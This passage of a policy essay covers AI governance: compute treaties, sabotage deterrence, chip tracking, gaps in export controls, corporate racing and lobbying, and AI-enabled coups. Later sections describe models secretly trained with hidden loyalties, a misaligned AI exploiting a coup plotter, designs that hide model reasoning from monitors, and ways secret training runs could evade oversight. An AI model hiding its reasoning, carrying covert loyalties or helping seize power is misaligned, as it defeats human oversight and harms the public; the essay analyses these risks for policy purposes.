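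A pause could also make the later take-off faster. If factories keep producing chips while training stops, developers will have far more compute when it resumes. A treaty would therefore have to limit the growth of compute as well as training.

So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. He wants broader coordination with China but also tighter controls on the chips it can buy. A longer American lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but it would also give China a reason to suspect that a treaty was meant to keep it behind. The harder it is for China to buy chips, the more it gains by making its own, which foreigners could not count or track.

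### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain rivals who won't sign an agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, the others sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Knowing this in advance is meant to deter each government from trying to build such an AI.

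Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. The threat can work even if governments don't trust their rivals, and a government has a strong motive to carry it out because it would lose whether or not the rival controlled its superintelligence. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments announce how they would respond to specific steps, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

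Nuclear deterrence is simpler, because a missile launch is an unmistakable event. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and Anthropic changed its mind within a day about whether it had crossed its own threshold. Foreign spies would have to judge this more accurately than the developer, and quickly. A software take-off needs no new buildings, so satellites might not detect it. Sabotage could also come too late if the developer had already copied the weights elsewhere. A government that struck too early might start a war between nuclear powers over a model that was no threat. The plan is most useful as an argument for negotiation, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to let others check what they are doing.

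### Checking compliance through chips

Inspectors can't see an algorithm from outside, but large-scale training needs physical equipment that is hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could register each chip at the factory and require its owner to report where it goes.

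The power needed for a training run also makes it easier to detect. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second might achieve 40% of that in practice and use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. On these assumptions, a 90-day run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, enough for a large town. Power companies would notice, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. A run at the EU's threshold needs only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary business.

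Once governments know where the chips are, developers could declare large training runs in advance, and inspectors could check the declarations against the data centres' records. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Chips could also help to verify where they are. For example, a computer in Singapore could send a chip a coded request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, and therefore not in China. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding such a feature through the chips' built-in software. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

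### How a secret project could escape the checks

Existing export controls have had serious gaps. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, of helping China to get restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the government issued no rule against this until 16 November.

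Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model involved. If those chips performed like the ones in the example above, they could carry out 27 runs at California's threshold at once. Congress is considering several bills to tighten the controls, including one that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

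Better algorithms weaken the checks even if no chip goes missing. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in three years, drawing less than two megawatts. The run would then be below the EU's threshold as well as California's. Inspectors could still keep a secret project from overtaking the leaders, who can use the same algorithms on far more chips, but not from reaching today's level a few years late. That would be dangerous if the leaders had stopped at that level because the next step is unsafe.

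Limits on large training runs also do not cover most of the research. By the estimate mentioned earlier, final training took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer could spread its experiments over several data centres and keep each one below the threshold. Inspectors would have to track total research compute, including the chips that run AI researchers, and distinguish those chips from the ones that serve customers.

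Open-weight models also limit what laws and agreements can achieve. They were less than a year behind the best closed models in late 2025, so an ability that governments restrict may be freely available some months later. A slowdown at the frontier would probably slow open-weight developers too, since some of them train on the leading models' answers. But nobody can enforce a 90-day wait on people who have already downloaded a model. Chip controls still help, because running even a free model takes chips. Someone with a few hundred chips can run a small group of AI researchers, while a company with a million can run enough of them to start a take-off.

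## Why safeguards get weakened: profit, rivalry and lobbying

Chip controls, waiting periods and monitoring all cost AI companies money or time. Suntzu expected the companies to weaken any such safeguard. The argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards fail even when everyone agrees that the harm is serious.
2. The profits from AI go mostly to people who are already rich and powerful.
3. Those people will protect their revenue ahead of the public.
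4. There are therefore next to no reliable safeguards against an AI disaster.

Suntzu supports step 1 with a single case, which shows that a safeguard can fail completely, but not how often safeguards fail. Failures also get far more attention than successes, because newspapers rarely report that a safeguard worked.

The evidence so far supports step 2. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies in 2026 are technology companies, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), and Nvidia alone is worth over $5 trillion. That value belongs to shareholders, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

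Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps, even if they are true. A company that cares only about revenue will still accept a safeguard if violating it would cost more than complying, or if the safeguard hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company. Step 3 therefore matters most, and Suntzu supported it with an imagined lawsuit.

### Suing a state that protects jobs

Lawsuits like Suntzu's imagined claim for lost revenue under the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) do exist. Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an independent tribunal instead of the country's own courts. Lightfoot and colleagues count more than 2,500 of these treaties.

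The company must have an investment in the country, such as a data centre, and show that the government broke a promise in the treaty. One common promise is fair and equitable treatment, which some tribunals take to protect an investor's legitimate expectations. Another is that the government will not expropriate an investment without compensation. Expropriation can include a rule that destroys most of an investment's value, as well as outright seizure. If the company wins, the tribunal usually orders the government to pay compensation. The rule stays in force unless the government decides it is too expensive to keep.

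The United States left the TPP in January 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven countries kept most of the text in a successor, the CPTPP, which entered into force on 30 December 2018 (Markert and Ishido (2023), in *The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*). They also suspended some investor rights. DFAT's *CPTPP suspensions explained*, from Australia's foreign ministry, says that investors cannot bring claims over their contracts with a government or over official permission to invest, but can still bring claims for expropriation or for treatment below a minimum standard. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for Investment?* says that the suspended parts would have allowed more claims than Canada had accepted in the past.

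An American automation company now has no rights under this treaty unless it invests through a real business in a member country. Suppose instead that a Japanese company builds a $50 million robot service centre in Canada, and Canada then requires warehouses to employ a minimum number of people. If the centre's revenue falls by 30%, the company has lost money but not most of its investment, so a claim of expropriation would probably fail. Under the treaty, disappointing an investor's expectations is also not in itself a breach, even if the investor loses money. That provision was already in the TPP text published in 2015, so lost revenue alone would not have been enough in Suntzu's example either. The company would have a better case if Canada exempted Canadian robot makers from the rule.

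Many older treaties give governments less protection. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) finds their exceptions too narrow to cover the reasons governments might want to restrict AI. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, lists preserving traditional jobs among those reasons and expects companies to bring claims, but describes no case. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* likewise treats AI rules as a matter for future tribunals. Lightfoot and colleagues found few claims by technology companies, and most of those were not about new regulation. No one seems to have brought a claim against a rule on AI or automation yet, though the parties sometimes keep a case confidential.

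However, the threat of a claim may be enough. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, has threatened the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim after the Dutch government blocked its operations on national security grounds. A small country might drop a plan to protect jobs rather than risk a claim of that size, and outsiders might never hear of it. AFTINET's *Submission to the General Review of the Comprehensive and Progressive Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2026), from an Australian campaign group, calls for the CPTPP's members to abolish investors' claims. Suntzu identified a real danger to job safeguards, but companies have easier ways to weaken them.

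### How a race weakens safeguards without bad intent

Companies can also cut their own safeguards because they fear a rival will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

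Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains *εse* ÷ *μ*. But it already had a 1 ÷ *n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous if it does, so it loses *ε* ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 1.

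| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The danger rises with more teams and more enmity between them, and falls if capability matters more than risk-taking. When *μ*, which measures the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 2, two bitter rivals who don't know their own or each other's capability take full precautions. Surprisingly, information increases the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. AI companies publish their test scores, so they have a good idea of where they stand. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, though, because it would also keep out inspectors.

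No team in the model wants a disaster, and every team would gain from a binding rule that made both teams take full precautions. In the table's first row, each team has a 50% chance of winning and its AI then has a 50% chance of working, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Under that rule, the more capable team would still win, and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5. A selfish company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring precautions even while it cuts its own.

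AI companies have been asking for such laws. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had blamed a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for increasing the risk, as quoted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

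The model understates companies' incentive to take precautions that customers want. A company whose AI leaks customers' files loses business, so some precautions pay for themselves. The model also understates the risk of disaster by assuming that only the winner can cause one. A real company in third place could also lose control of a dangerous system.

### Promises to the White House and to the public

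In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting the weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

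A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. A company may not want to reveal its defences to thieves, and some that scored zero on protecting weights hardly develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. If the companies' own accounts are true, 53% is a minimum for compliance. The bigger problem is that the White House set up no way to check, so outsiders don't know how much higher the true figure is. The September 2026 accord provides for auditors but is also voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

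Companies have also openly withdrawn promises. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which no longer tracked persuasion as a severe risk. The first version had covered persuasion along with hacking, weapons and models that act on their own, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The second version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One company's carelessness can therefore lower another's standards, much as in the race model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop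 training.

OpenAI had earlier promised 20% of its compute to a team working on the alignment of very capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*).

These changes support step 3 of Suntzu's argument, but profit isn't the only possible motive. Even people who sincerely want safety can see little point in promising to stop if their rivals continue. Companies have also voluntarily accepted some costly safeguards, such as OpenAI's pauses. Such promises are still unreliable because a company can withdraw them when they become expensive.

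### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety staff can warn outsiders when a company weakens a safeguard, but they depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times.

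Today's models write out much of their reasoning, which lets people check it for signs of bad behaviour. The three researchers had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but hide more of that reasoning. In August Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs. Balesni shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside OpenAI, and says the company had authorised this and that the document contained no secrets. Korbak was working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

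On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as a suspect. They asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking anything.

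OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that the breach went beyond what the researchers have described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak believes that raising concerns was the real reason, and says in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the only reason the company gave, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the stated reason was repeatedly opening an executive's email. Wang had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year before, and says the email in question was opened by mistake and reported at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

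Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, since a leak could help rivals build models that are harder to monitor. But the dismissals could weaken a safeguard even if they were justified. Staff who don't know which conversation broke the rules may stop talking to outside evaluators, and Korbak says some former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them. Korbak wants clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and these would help both sides. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would pull back from outside oversight. So far it has not, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

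### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies funded both sides of the fight over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms, which suggests that they were not all simply protecting their revenue from regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action.

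These two groups account for only part of the money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mainly to Republicans. Some of this presumably went through Leading the Future. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, though he has many interests besides AI.

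The spending had mixed results. Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent more lost. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

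Public opinion limited how much influence the money could buy. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

Opponents of regulation still have an advantage, because a bill has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto. If it has an independent 70% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 34%. Opponents who halve the chance at one stage cut the overall chance to 17%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 49%. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, Congress had passed no new law on it.

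Rules made without Congress are easier to undo. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiations were enough to end the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The government reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, but soon relented. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want a new expert agency, with rules set by law. Companies could lobby an agency too, but they would have to do so more openly.

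### Whether companies want rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses AI companies of wanting too much regulation. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks argued that big companies can afford the plan's fixed costs, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Spending $20 million a year on audits and evaluators, for instance, would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million.

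A revenue threshold like California's can solve much of this problem. Amodei's plan also targets frontier developers, so a hospital that adapts a small model would not need an embedded evaluator. But thresholds don't protect a new company that tries to train a frontier model, the competitor Anthropic and OpenAI have most reason to fear. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards, so a high threshold can exempt dangerous models.

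Rules that shut out rivals may still make people safer. In the race model, cutting the number of bitter rivals from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. It would also leave more of the profit and power with the remaining two, which worries Suntzu. Karpf, who notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, doubts that the industry should police itself.

One test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules that could hurt it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases, including Anthropic's. A company that only wanted to keep out start-ups would be unlikely to ask for that, though it might if it expected Congress never to agree.

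*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they would have to pay for, such as those caused by a faulty medical answer. It works less well for disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion can pay at most a tenth of $10 trillion in damage. Courts also award compensation only after the harm is done, and a hard take-off might leave nobody able to collect it.

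### Safeguards that worked

Some safeguards have survived strong commercial or military pressure. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty controls. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years but began supporting an international limit in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and a global rule would also bind its foreign competitors. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes.

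The system also detected a serious breach in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers faced less resistance, although the weapon was real. China had already offered a blinding laser for export, and the United States cancelled a laser weapon programme that year. But armies gave up little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. They could keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as well as all their other weapons.

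Airlines show that an industry can stay profitable under strict safety rules. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the improvement came from better technology, but regulators also certify aircraft, independent investigators examine crashes, and pilots can report mistakes confidentially. Airlines have a commercial reason to accept these safeguards, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from the others.

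Even this system failed under commercial pressure. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and the American regulator left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The regulator then grounded the model for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules.

The table compares these cases with the dangers from AI. It includes four conditions that help a safeguard to last.

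| | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Visible breaches | Firms that gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Makers of substitutes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Hardly any |
| Airline safety | Aircraft makers, but not airlines | No | Yes, through crashes | Most airlines |
| Job loss from AI | No, millions of employers decide | No | Dismissals, but not their cause | Few |
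| Drones, hacking and propaganda | No | Rarely | Attacks, but often not preparations | Security companies |
| Hard take-off | Yes | Partly | Large training runs, but not better algorithms | Perhaps the leading developers |

Suntzu's argument works best for rules that make employers keep people whom AI could replace. Millions of employers would have to comply, and they would have to keep paying the wages they want to save. The argument works less well for benefits paid out of taxes, because these let employers use AI and keep most of the gain. American employers have paid payroll taxes for unemployment insurance since the 1930s, and although lobbying can keep the benefits low, it has not abolished them.

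Profit is only part of the problem for safeguards against political destabilisation. Commercial interests may explain why platforms cut their safety teams, but they don't explain why al-Qaeda's branches attack army bases. Profit also partly supports safeguards, because companies that sell drone defences or repair software earn more when governments take the threat seriously.

A hard take-off resembles the CFC case in that a handful of companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them depend on the same few chip suppliers. Customers could also keep using today's models during a slowdown, though investors have paid for much better ones. The important difference is that if one developer lost control of a rapidly improving AI, governments might not get the chance to correct the rules afterwards. The ozone layer survived several years of illegal CFC production, and regulators repaired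 the rules for the 737 MAX after two crashes.

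## How the three risks affect one another

A government can repair a failed rule only if it still works well enough to pass a new one. Mass unemployment or a fast take-off could leave it too weak to do so, and a frightened government might make a take-off more likely. Many people already expect the dangers to occur together. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024. Of these, 41% expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment, 39% a major deterioration of democracy, and 34% superintelligent machines beyond human control. If these beliefs were unrelated, about 5% of people would hold all three, but the survey's statistical model implies that about 13% do. Some people may expect the worst of everything, so each link between the risks needs its own evidence.

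### From lost jobs to votes and riots

Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. That is no more than are laid off in the United States in a typical month, yet it helped Donald Trump win office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s, according to *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an Economist leader in the Hindustan Times. The losses did so much political damage partly because they were concentrated in factory towns with little other work.

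The economists Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Frey, Berger and Chen calculated that she would also have won those states, and therefore the presidency, without the latest rise in the use of industrial robots. Both can be right, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so anything that changed one vote in 200 could have decided the result. For the same reason, neither calculation shows that job loss was the main cause of Trump's support.

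Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that those more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure because robots may already have pushed them out of a better one, so the researchers estimated which job each voter would probably have had before robots came into use.

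The evidence on AI is less clear. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. People who thought AI likely to replace them were no more likely to favour a right-wing or populist party, and many of them expected AI to create work elsewhere in their industry. People who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much gloomier about its effect on politics, and in Britain they were more likely to think the system was rigged. The survey can't establish whether fear of AI causes distrust of politics or the reverse. It also measures expectations, whereas the China shock changed votes after people had lost their jobs.

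If AI does win votes for the radical right, automation may speed up. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments and found that radical-right parties side with the mainstream right in promoting AI. Across all parties, 55% of proposed responses to AI's effects on work were for investment and adoption, and only 2.3% were for compensating workers. But fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work, so parties could still change position if many voters lost their jobs.

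Most American voters at the midterms already thought AI would do more harm than good, although unemployment was only 4.2%. But only about a quarter called AI crucial to their vote, and far more cared about prices, according to a poll of about 100,000 voters reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026).

Political destabilisation means more than an election that brings in a new government. The English riots of 1830 came closer to it. Farm workers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, and Caprettini and Voth found that riots were much more likely in parishes where newspapers had advertised the machines. The link was weaker where workers could find industrial jobs nearby. The government put down the riots within months, so even violent unrest over machines need not bring down a state.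 Office workers have more political influence than farm labourers had, but many live in large cities with a wide choice of jobs, which may make their job losses less likely to cause unrest than those in a factory town.

### How political conflict changes the pace of AI

Governments that feel threatened have a reason to build powerful AI sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's strength may come to depend on how many chips it has. They also describe weapons that AI might make possible, such as a way to track nuclear submarines. A country whose rival could find its submarines could no longer be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. Even a small chance of such a weapon could persuade a government that it must not let a rival build powerful AI first.

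Fear also makes agreements harder, since each side expects the other to cheat. In the race model, greater enmity alone can lead two teams to go from taking full precautions to running a 50% chance of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But fear can also lead rivals to negotiate. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but on nothing comparable to the test ban.

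Conflict within a country can slow AI development. In CBS News (2026) exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Goldman Sachs forecasts, according to Hindustan Times, that data centres' share of peak American power demand will roughly double from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027, so refusals by many communities could limit the growth of compute. People in earlier CBS polls worried mainly about the environment and local resources, so this opposition is weak evidence of concern about job loss. It also cannot be relied on to slow a take-off, because developers can build elsewhere and run better software on the chips they already have.

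### What a take-off would do to jobs

A software take-off would threaten office jobs such as accounting first, because AI needs only chips to do them. To do manual jobs such as plumbing, it would also need robots. Factories around the world install about half a million industrial robots a year. If production doubled every year and each robot replaced one worker, manufacturers would not have made enough robots to replace half of America's roughly 160 million workers until the eighth year, and other countries would want robots too. A superhuman AI might design robots that are much quicker to build, but people or machines would still have to build the mines and factories.

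Even office jobs might not all disappear at once, because companies would need enough chips to run the AI, and developers might prefer to use those chips for research. But a two-year training course would be little help to accountants whose jobs disappeared within months. If tens of millions of office workers tried to become plumbers and carers, they would push down wages in those jobs years before robots could do the work.

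### How a small group could seize a state

A take-off could also widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose a developer's software doubles in quality after 12 months, again after another 6, then after another 3 and another 1.5, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. If growth is smooth, the leader's software is 25% better than the rival's after 12 months, twice as good after 21 and three times as good after 22.5. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would stay 19% ahead.

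*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such an advantage could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a state. Today a coup needs many helpers, who can refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this protection in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. An employee of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model could pass on its loyalty to the military and government systems it helped to build. A small group could also keep exclusive access to an AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than any of its opponents can. Davidson and colleagues consider political leaders, military officials and the heads of AI projects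 the most likely to try, even in established democracies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, who runs one of those projects, has named AI companies as a risk because of their data centres, expertise and influence over users.

One objection is that nobody will have such an AI to themselves for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* puts the best models at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. A lead that short is reassuring at today's pace, but in the example above, a three-month lead eventually means software three times as good. The estimate also leaves out models that companies never release.

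*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why courts, elections and rival institutions would fail to correct the imbalance. Davidson and colleagues answer that, in the army and the civil service, machines could replace the people who now refuse unlawful orders. That would take more automation than any state has reached, since armies still need soldiers and people still fly most drones.

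A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter could not easily use other people to control it. This risk may deter cautious plotters, but it makes a coup attempt by a reckless one more dangerous.

A coup that relies on hacking would need less automation. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* describes how plotters with a model like Claude Mythos could disable or take over enough autonomous weapons to decide a constitutional crisis in their favour. They would need fewer accomplices than before, but this would work only in a country whose army relies heavily on such weapons.

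### Who should hold the strongest models

Restricting a strong model to a few trusted organisations limits misuse, but it gives more power to those who hold it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it also decided which companies could use it to defend themselves. The post on Mythos praises the head start this gave defenders but objects that a private company chose them by its own criteria, without democratic accountability. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) likewise argues that good intentions are not a system of government, and prefers open science.

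If a developer publishes the weights instead, no company can deny a hospital or a small country the means to defend itself, but criminals get the same model. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that restricting AI makes the eventual shock more sudden, because society has had less practice at defending itself. This is a good argument against restricting models whose dangers people can learn to handle, such as those that find flaws in ordinary software. It is much weaker for models whose first serious misuse could kill millions.

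Several holders of an AI model who can check each other may be safer than one holder or many. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per year of letting criminals steal the model, and a 10% chance of failing to resist if someone tries to use it to seize power. With three independent holders, the chance of a theft rises to 3%, but the chance that nobody resists falls to 0.1%. With ten, the chance of a theft is almost 10%, with hardly any further protection against a coup. The weakness of this example is its assumption that the holders are independent, since one government could put pressure on every holder in its territory.

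Davidson and colleagues therefore also want outside audits, transparency, monitoring and better security. These measures also help against misaligned AI, because an auditor looking for a secret loyalty is looking for a hidden goal, however it got there. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient, and that badly executed plans could backfire.

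### Income support and dependence

Income support could keep job loss from turning into unrest, though it has not reliably kept voters away from populists. Jacobs cites research finding that generous welfare did little to soften the political backlash against earlier technology. American aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade didn't stop the backlash either, but it reached so few that this is weak evidence. Cutting support seems to make unrest more likely. Ponticelli and Voth studied Europe from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, demonstrations and other unrest became more common when governments cut spending.

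Money may not satisfy people who lose their jobs, because they lose more than pay. In Jacobs's survey, 20% of workers said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. They might answer differently if the offer were real.

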